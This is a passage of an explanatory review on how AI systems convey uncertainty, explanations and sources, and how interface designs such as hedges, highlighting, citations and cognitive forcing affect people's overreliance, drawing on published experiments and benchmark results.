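Token probabilities mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. A model that could equally well write "doctor" or "physician" splits the probability between them, so either word looks uncertain even when the fact is not in question. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, point out that the probability of generating a particular text may not be what users mean by uncertainty. Developers also can't always get these numbers. For an experiment on highlighting, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) used GPT-3 because the newer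 GPT-3.5 did not provide token probabilities.

When token probabilities aren't available, a developer can prompt the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. This works with any chat system, but the stated percentage is generated text. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that it is less accurate than a figure based on token probabilities, though prompting the model to reason step by step helps.

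Another method is to ask the same question several times and group the answers that mean the same thing. If eight answers out of ten name the same drug, the confidence is 80%. Grouping by meaning removes the "doctor" and "physician" problem, but ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one. A model that has learned a false fact may also repeat it all ten times.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To summarise such gaps over all levels of confidence, researchers sort answers into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and calculate the expected calibration error:

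ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here N is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence and acc(Bₘ) is the share that are right. All 100 answers in the example fall into one bin, so the ECE is (100/100) × |0.90 − 0.70| = 0.20. If the model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 of them are right, the second bin adds nothing and the ECE falls to 0.10, even though the answers at 90% confidence are no more reliable than before.

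A tool can have a low ECE and still show misleading or uninformative confidence figures. Suppose a fraud tool labels 100 claims at 90% confidence, 50 of them routine and 50 for rare procedures, and is right on all the routine claims but only 40 of the others. It is right on 90 claims in all, so its ECE is zero, but 90% is too low for the routine claims and too high for the rare procedures. A tool can also reach an ECE of zero by showing the same figure for every label. If it is right 70% of the time and always shows 70%, the figure doesn't help the reviewer decide which labels to check.

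For this reason, Steyvers and colleagues also report a measure of discrimination, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tool that always shows 70% is perfectly calibrated but discriminates no better than chance.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that these measures, which come from classification, are too narrow for language models and especially for agents. An agent repeatedly has to decide whether to act, gather more evidence or ask for help, and a single figure for the final answer doesn't cover those decisions. Small errors also accumulate. If each of 20 independent steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 36%.

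### What readers infer from plain text

A number is the most direct way to show how sure a system is. In an early test, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing a classifier's confidence in each prediction brought people's trust closer to the classifier's actual reliability but was not enough to improve their decisions. They suggested that to do so, people also need knowledge that the AI lacks. Kim and colleagues cite a later experiment in which numerical confidence improved performance, but note that people, including experts, often misread numbers and charts of uncertainty.

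Most chat systems don't show a confidence score, so readers have to judge an answer by its text. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. They took answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and from a version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. They chose the questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which kept the models' accuracy between 50% and 63%. Across two experiments, 301 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own confidence score.

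With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, barely above chance. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations left out information that could have helped readers. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. All three models are now old, so these gaps may have changed in size.

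The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", or a close variant, and was long, short or just that opening and the answer. The median long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest kind had about nine. People were less confident when the wording was more doubtful, as they should be. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

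The researchers then used their existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence, without building such a system. They kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to suit the model's confidence. People's estimates in this subset were better calibrated and discriminated better.

But people's answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them did not know the subject, so realising that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. This result fits Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's explanation well.

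### Hedges

Kim and colleagues tested hedges with 404 participants, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Three groups saw responses adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which were right on four questions and wrong on four, while a fourth group worked without AI. In the first group, half of the responses began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the second, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group saw no hedges.

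| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement with the system and raised people's accuracy. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the experiment doesn't show that first-person hedges work better. People without AI did best, which is unsurprising because the system was wrong half the time.

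The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was right. When the AI was wrong, participants in the first-person group answered 52.0% of questions correctly if it hedged and 43.6% if it did not. When the AI was right, a hedge reduced their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. Hedges made participants more reluctant to agree with the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. Calculated from these figures, d′, which measures that ability, was about 1.3 with or without a hedge.

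Extra reluctance to rely on the AI helps when the AI is often wrong. If a hedge placed at random gains 8.4 points on wrong answers and loses 3.0 points on right ones, it stops helping once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. This is a rough estimate from an exploratory analysis, and many current systems are more accurate than that on ordinary questions. For those systems, hedges help only if they appear mainly on wrong answers.

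Hedging on every answer, like hedging at random, doesn't show readers which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and hedges on 80 of the wrong answers and 180 of the right ones. A hedged answer then has a 31% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one a 3% chance, so a reader knows which answers to check first. If the system hedges on all 1,000, a hedged answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, which is what the reader would have assumed anyway. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which simple, permanent disclaimers did help against overreliance. Such disclaimers can make people more cautious in general, but don't help them choose which answers to check.

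Frequent hedging also made participants less willing to use the system. Those who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. One participant who saw the hedges called the system "very non-committal".

Hedges are also imprecise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many phrases on groups of 25 people and recorded how many relied on an answer that began with each one. 24 people relied on the answer when it began with "I am certain it's", and one did when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". "I'm pretty sure it's" split readers almost evenly, with 13 relying on the answer. A developer might treat "I'm fairly sure it's" as a synonym, but 17 people relied on the answer that began with it. In such small groups, that difference of four people could be chance.

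Readers disagree about why a system hedges, too. When Kim and colleagues asked 186 participants, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly, for instance because it found conflicting information. A few suspected that the system hedged to avoid liability or to seem thoughtful, and people who believe this have little reason to check the answer.

Researchers have to find out what people take hedges to mean before they can measure them as strictly as numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a dataset built for this purpose. A language model wrote 50 versions of each answer, ranging from highly confident to a refusal, and people then annotated them. Once a phrase has a typical percentage, researchers can apply the formula for calibration error to it as well.

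### Highlighted words

A single confidence figure or hedge applies to a whole answer, even when only part of it is doubtful. Highlighting can mark the doubtful part. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, people used a search tool built on a language model to compare pairs of cars by cargo space and length. Some saw the model's low-confidence numbers highlighted. The first two comparisons were easy for the tool, but it often made a mistake on the third, which the highlighting marked. Kim and colleagues count this experiment among those that suggest expressing uncertainty is promising, particularly when the estimates are well calibrated.

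The estimates were good in this case because the researchers had chosen a task in which the mistakes came with low confidence. Mistakes made with high confidence get no warning. In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 answers given at 90% confidence are wrong, and an interface that marks only answers below 70% marks none of them. Better calibration reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a perfectly calibrated model would still make 10 unmarked errors in 100 answers at 90% confidence.

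Villavicencio and colleagues tested displays that showed a model's confidence estimates without correcting for its overconfidence. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. The participants were split into four groups of 48, which saw the same answers but different displays of uncertainty. One group saw a bar with a single figure for the whole answer. Another saw words shaded in red, with darker shading for more uncertain words. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own figure. The fourth group saw no information about uncertainty.

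No display improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it. Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, possibly because shading a few words makes the rest look checked. Agreement rose for wrong answers as well as right ones, so people followed the AI more but did not get better at telling when it was right. Participants were divided on the shading, and some said it helped them see where to verify.

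Participants checked their answers less when they saw the argument diagram, even though it made them less confident in those answers. They clicked on a source link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they had no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. One wrote that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability from it alone, but participants' accuracy provides no evidence that they judged it well.

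The three displays also differed in the source of their estimates. The shading used token probabilities and the other two used the model's own statements, so it's unclear from the experiment whether the level of detail or the source of the estimates caused the differences in results. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite contrary evidence on highlighting, from experiments in which word-level cues reduced overreliance, though the cues often slowed people down and didn't reliably make them better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

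A warning can also include the reason for the system's uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes work on explaining the sources of a model's uncertainty when it checks facts. For the claims reviewer, a note that the hospital's record and the invoice give different dates would be more useful than "60%", because the reviewer would know what to look up. The results with the argument diagram are a reason to test whether reviewers then look it up.

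### Declining to answer

A system can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a well-calibrated model faces 100 questions, 60 at 95% confidence and 40 at 50% confidence. If it answers all of them, it gets 77 right and 23 wrong. If it declines the 40 doubtful ones, only 3 answers are wrong, but the user also loses 20 right answers.

Tests that count only right answers reward guessing, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the average score, while declining to answer never does. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, calculates a net score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining. An answer with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so answering raises the net score on average only when p is above one half.

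The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It indicates how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November 2026 rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most computation. The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

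Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answered 79% of the questions correctly at maximum effort and had a net score of 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9% or so. Its hallucination rate was therefore roughly 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy, so the two most accurate models both gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions they did not answer correctly.

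A model with a high rate can still get most of its answers right. Fable 5.2 was wrong on about one in eight of the questions it answered outright. A model can also have a low rate without being able to answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the next lowest rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score zero.

Guessing seems to have become less common in OpenAI's models during 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, which then had the highest accuracy, at 57%. Artificial Analysis has since removed the easiest questions from the test, so that rate is not strictly comparable with later ones.

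How often a system should decline to answer depends on how much harm its mistakes do. If one wrong answer cancels out the benefit of nine right ones, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 90%. A developer could set that threshold for the claims tool and send every other claim to the reviewer without a label. This works only if the tool's probabilities are well calibrated. If the tool is right on only 70% of the claims to which it assigns a 91% probability of being right, it will still label all of them, and those labels will do more harm than good on average.

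## Showing reasons and sources, and getting people to check them

If the claims reviewer's screen shows "likely fraudulent, 80%" and adds "same invoice number as a claim paid in March", the reviewer can open the March claim and compare the two. Most explanations are harder to check, and people often accept an output without trying to check it.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output, and interfaces usually show the scores as highlights. In a linear model, such as the one in the claims-auditing tool, the scores follow directly from the learned weights. For a more complex model, developers have to estimate the scores. Sun describes several methods, such as deleting a word and recording how much the output changes, or calculating how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word.

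*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model, called a local surrogate, to a complex model's scores for variants of a single case. If a claim has a duplicate invoice number and comes from a clinic in another state, LIME creates variants without one or both of these features and records the complex model's score for each.

| Duplicate invoice number | Clinic in another state | Complex model's score |
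|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Yes | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 30% |
| No | No | 20% |

A linear surrogate fits these scores exactly, with a baseline of 20 points, plus 50 for the duplicate invoice number and 10 for the clinic. The screen would therefore highlight the invoice number strongly and the clinic's address faintly.

A surrogate can also misrepresent the model. If the complex model gave 80% when both features were present and 20% in the other three cases, a linear surrogate that weighted all four cases equally would credit each feature with 30 points. A reviewer would then think either feature raises the score by itself, which is false. Methods that score pairs of features together can capture such combinations. Real claims have far too many features for LIME to try every variant, so it uses a sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this sampling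 makes the explanation itself uncertain.

Explanation by example shows past cases that resemble the current one, as in the experiments with photographs of meals. The system may pick the most similar cases or estimate which training cases had the most influence on the output.

Chat systems usually provide a written rationale, which is text that supports the answer, even if nobody asks for one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is probably because developers train the models on human ratings and people prefer longer answers.

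Citations link an answer to documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches for documents first and passes them to the model along with the question. Other systems look for supporting documents after the model has answered.

A chain of thought, or reasoning steps, is text that a model generates before its final answer. A product may show all of this text, a summary or none of it.

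### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and easy to understand, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input or the reasoning steps and checking whether the output changes. If deleting the words an explanation highlights leaves a score unchanged, the model probably did not depend on them. If a model gives the same answer after someone plants an error in its reasoning steps, the answer may not have depended on those steps. These tests are imperfect, and Sun includes a framework for checking how reliable they are for chains of thought.

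To prepare explanations for an experiment, Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions, each with a right or wrong answer, and asked why that answer was correct. It wrote fluent justifications in both cases, much like its ordinary responses. These justifications were plausible, but they could not be faithful accounts of how the model had reached the answers, because the researchers had supplied them.

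In a separate think-aloud study with 16 people, nine thought ChatGPT's responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some gave the sources as their reason, and others the step-by-step form. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed, and one of them described the responses as "answers that look like an explanation".

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the practical difference with a hypothetical clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. One tool adds 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that indicates heart damage) and 0.5 for age over 65. It subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause other than the heart, and recommends a same-day appointment at 2 points. A patient over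 65 with an abnormal trace scores 1.5 while the troponin test is pending and 2.5 if the level is high, so a doctor can work out what would change the recommendation. The doctor then asks a chatbot what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and it replies that this depends on the overall picture. Its rationale sounds reasonable, but the doctor can't use it to predict what the system will do.

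*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that faithfulness is largely irrelevant for a single decision, because what helps people is being able to confirm the answer. If the March claim really has the same invoice number, the reviewer has good evidence of a duplicate bill, even if the model responded to something else. But someone deciding whether to use the tool on a new type of claim needs to know what the model responds to, as does a patient who wants to know why the insurer's system flagged their bill.

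### The same reassurance for right and wrong answers

Researchers had hoped that people would read an explanation, notice when it made no sense and reject the output. In early experiments, people made better decisions with an AI that gave explanations than they did alone, which seemed encouraging. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people with the AI were right 75% of the time, far more often than people alone but less often than the AI alone. When an AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation.

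Bansal and colleagues therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered law-school admission questions that needed logical reasoning. Each version of each task had about 100 participants. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the admission questions.

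On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting its answer reached 88%. Adding explanations produced no significant gain in any of the three tasks, and highlights a researcher chose by hand worked no better than automatic ones.

Those averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes. The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence against the AI's answer when its confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence answers less often, but were no more accurate overall. In each set of reviews, 18 of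 the 25 low-confidence answers were right, so the highlighting cast doubt on more right answers than wrong ones.

Showing how a model works can also distract people from the case in front of them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the apartment-price experiments, which involved 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated prices either without a model or with one of four presentations of the same predictions. The model used two or eight features of each apartment, and its weights were visible or hidden. People who saw a two-feature model with visible weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more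 accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, although the weight for bathrooms showed what was wrong. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note about the apartment's unusual layout, and for them seeing the weights made almost no difference. This supports the idea that participants without the note had too much to look at.

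### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh, often unconsciously, the effort of checking against its benefit. Suppose the fraud tool is wrong on 10% of claims and each wrong decision causes 100 minutes of extra work later. A check that always catches the mistake saves an average of 10 minutes per claim, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than 10 minutes. Going through a claim from scratch takes 30 minutes, so the reviewer has a reason to accept the label unchecked. The note about the March invoice cuts the check to two minutes, which makes it worthwhile. If the tool instead gives a page of text about billing patterns that takes 25 minutes to verify, checking still takes more time than it saves.

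The researchers tested this account on 731 people, mostly with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer. Others also saw its path as a highlighted line, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

On small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the line made no difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes it reduced overreliance, as the account predicts. The researchers had also expected a reduction on medium mazes but did not find one. Another group saw the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which took more work to follow through the maze. They overrelied more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each solved maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In a final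 variation, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

Mazes are a favourable case because anyone can see a line cross a wall, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with that evidence. Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations help a person and an AI outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. They compare tasks that allow this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

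Fok and Weld also sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed such a check. In the five cases where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with the AI did not outperform both, and in the remaining three, the AI's answer and confidence had been enough without an explanation. The pattern fits the claim well, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the studies. Bansal and colleagues had classified one of the five, a quiz experiment, as a case where the AI would have done better alone.

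For many decisions, no explanation can provide a quick check. A judge may see that a defendant's age raised a risk score, but can't verify that the defendant will commit another crime. Some checks can also support an answer but not rule it out. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but another path might still lead to the same exit. Similarly, a matching invoice number is good evidence for a fraud label, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the claim is honest.

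### Sources and contradictions in chat answers

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources, separately and together, in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI, which was wrong half the time. The response gave an answer alone or with an explanation, links to three web pages, or both. The pages were real and mostly accurate. The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly.

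| Response | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But the benefit was modest. With sources alone, people accepted 68% of the wrong answers, compared with 73% of the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help, so the AI's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

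The best format depends on how often the AI is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised users' accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held at other error rates, sources alone would be better only for an AI that is right less than about 57% of the time. Many chat systems are more accurate than that on ordinary questions, so showing both would lead to more right answers overall, but users would miss more of the AI's mistakes.

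People clicked a link in 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Part of that difference may be because people who open sources differ in other ways from those who don't. Although the sources were mostly accurate, people who opened one still got most of these questions wrong, perhaps because finding the one relevant fact on a web page took more effort than they were willing to make.

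Some explanations included facts that contradicted the answer. One response said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictions like this, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. So contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but most people missed or ignored them, even when a simple division would have revealed the error. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory, so differences between the questions could account for some of the effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

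In everyday use, chatbots often give users no source to open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Among responses that made a checkable claim or recommendation and that users replied to, 31.9% referred to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The records may be missing some links that users saw. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these responses. When a user asks "Are you sure?", the answer comes from the same system that made the claim, and the records don't show whether anyone checked elsewhere.

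There is less evidence about displayed reasoning steps. Biswas and Lin found that when users were seeking information and the record included reasoning text, they leaned more towards disputing the answer than towards asking for evidence. The steps may have exposed mistakes, but they were not randomly assigned, and models that show their reasoning may also get different questions. As with the written maze directions, a mistake may be present in a long chain of thought but take work to find. The cost-benefit account therefore predicts that showing the steps will help little unless the interface points people to one they can check quickly.

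Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail to make sources easier to check by linking them to individual statements. The system uses language models to break an AI's answer and its source papers into separate statements. It then marks statements in the answer that lack support and findings in the papers that the answer leaves out. In the study, 26 researchers questioned an AI about papers and then edited text it had written, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations.

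The researchers trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail, but they changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. The study measured these changes by edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, adjusted for length. Edit distance doesn't show whether the researchers corrected the most important errors. They had limited time, and the extra information cluttered the screen. PaperTrail also made only part of the job easier, because someone who sees that a statement lacks support still has to find the right information and rewrite the sentence.

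### Making people think first

Designers can also leave an explanation unchanged and add a step that makes people think about the case. This is called cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before a diagnosis, or answer a question that makes them rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of it with 199 people.

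Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. In the forcing versions, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

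When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, people followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People without any AI help were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other.

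Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 56% of the time with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That 5-point loss on three quarters of the questions roughly cancelled out the 19-point gain on the quarter where the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

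The researchers also checked whether the benefit depended on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. They concluded that forcing helped high scorers more, but this depends on how success is measured. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised high scorers' success rate from 2% to 11% on the full task, which required choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Low scorers' rate rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be chance. Both groups got much better at avoiding the AI's mistake and choosing the right ingredient, with success rates rising from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers.

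The apartment-price experiments provide some support for answering first. In the third one, 999 people estimated every price before they learned that there would be any advice. Those who then saw a model with visible weights corrected its mistakes better than people in the first two experiments had, though other differences between the experiments could have contributed. Vasconcelos and colleagues regard cognitive forcing as another way to change the time and effort needed to check or accept an AI's answer. A person who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's with little extra effort, and a 30-second wait makes accepting the AI's answer slower.

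Later tests with language models have had mixed results. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite experiments in which withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance but had the same drawbacks as highlighting uncertain words. Writing tasks may have no single answer to give first. Welzel and Vincent built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how closely their text matches an AI's suggestion. The editor seemed to make people more aware of what they had reused, but only four people tried it.

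Forcing takes time on every case, including the many where the AI is right. If a tool is wrong on one claim in four, a 30-second wait on every claim adds up to two minutes per wrong label. If the wait lowers overreliance by 16 points, as the forcing designs did on average in the meal experiment, the reviewer spends about 12 minutes waiting for each wrong label they no longer follow. With a tool that is wrong on one claim in 100, that time rises to more than five hours. An insurer could limit the wait to expensive claims or, if the tool's confidence is well calibrated, to those with low confidence.

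### What people like and what reduces their errors

People often prefer designs that lead them to miss more errors. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each AI response justified its answer. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.5 when the AI was right and from 2.8 to 5.5 when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time if it gave no explanation or sources, compared with 28% if it gave an explanation.

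Explanations can also seem more helpful than they are. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged beer reviews with an AI's assistance. 70% said the assistance was helpful when it included highlights chosen by a researcher, compared with 57% when it showed only the AI's confidence, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

Buçinca and colleagues report a conflict between how much people like an interface and how well it protects them from errors. In their data, people who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use the system, did worse when the AI was wrong. The designs differed less than this suggests. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.6 for the forcing designs and 3.8 for immediate suggestions, and neither this difference nor the one in trust was statistically significant. People found the forcing designs more complex, but no more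 difficult to use for the task.

These preferences can influence what developers build, especially when they train chat models on human ratings. A model trained on ratings like those in the 2025 experiment would learn to add an explanation to every answer, because explanations raised ratings just as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Kim and colleagues recommend evaluating explanations by whether people rely on the right answers, as well as by satisfaction. Participants in their experiment never found out during the task which answers were wrong. A claims reviewer may not find out either, and undiscovered mistakes wouldn't lower the reviewer's rating of the tool.

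## Telling a system what is wanted

A user who finds that an output is wrong still needs a better one. Steering means changing what a system produces through words, examples, direct controls or changes to the model's internal state. Suppose the claims reviewer has confirmed the duplicate invoice and asks an assistant to draft a letter requesting the hospital's records. The draft reads like an accusation, and the reviewer wants it friendlier but still firm about the deadline. The reviewer could describe the change, point to the sentence that sounds accusatory, choose a different draft or move a slider labelled "warmth".

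### Writing a prompt

A prompt is the text instruction a person gives a model. It removes most of the steps between a goal and an action, because people can type what they want. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that this moves the difficulty earlier, to the point where people have to work out what they want and picture what the model could do with it. The paper divides this difficulty, the gulf of envisioning, into three gaps.

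The capability gap concerns what the task involves. Someone who cuts a two-page text to one page decides what to keep while editing, but someone who delegates the job must decide in advance or leave the choice to the model. The instruction gap concerns wording, since a small change in phrasing can produce a very different output. The intentionality gap appears when the output arrives. A person who typed only "Write a toast for Taylor" may never have considered how long or funny the toast should be, so they have little to judge it against and may accept a generic one.

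This account rests on cognitive science and an analysis of existing interfaces, but studies of people writing prompts are consistent with it. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that people without AI expertise struggled to write effective prompts. According to *PEDAL* (2026), a paper on sharing prompts for teaching and research, they often failed because they relied on their experience of instructing other people. In *DirectGPT*, Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that giving a model examples or repeating an instruction can help, but that people rarely do either because neither is natural in conversation. In their own experiment, eight of the 12 participants wrote to a chatbot much as they would to a person, and some thanked or encouraged it.

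People also have trouble improving a prompt that has failed. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 beginners who wrote and edited prompts for programming problems at their own level. Software automatically checked whether the resulting code was correct, but the beginners still struggled, so judging the output was not their only difficulty.

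Professionals have a milder version of the same problem. The developers in *Prompt Coach* (2026) stated their aim clearly but tended to leave out constraints, unusual cases and context. Their years of experience correlated only weakly with the quality of their prompts (0.11), accounting for about 1% of the variation. A language model scored the prompts, so this result depends partly on that model's criteria for a good prompt.

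### What newer models change

Some of this difficulty came from weaknesses of older models, which might ignore an instruction beginning "do not" or even do what it prohibited. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) suggests that the best prompts become simpler as models improve, so elaborate techniques developed for weaker models may become obsolete. Its evidence comes only from mathematical word problems, which contain everything needed for the answer, unlike a request for a letter, which doesn't include the reviewer's view of how firm to be.

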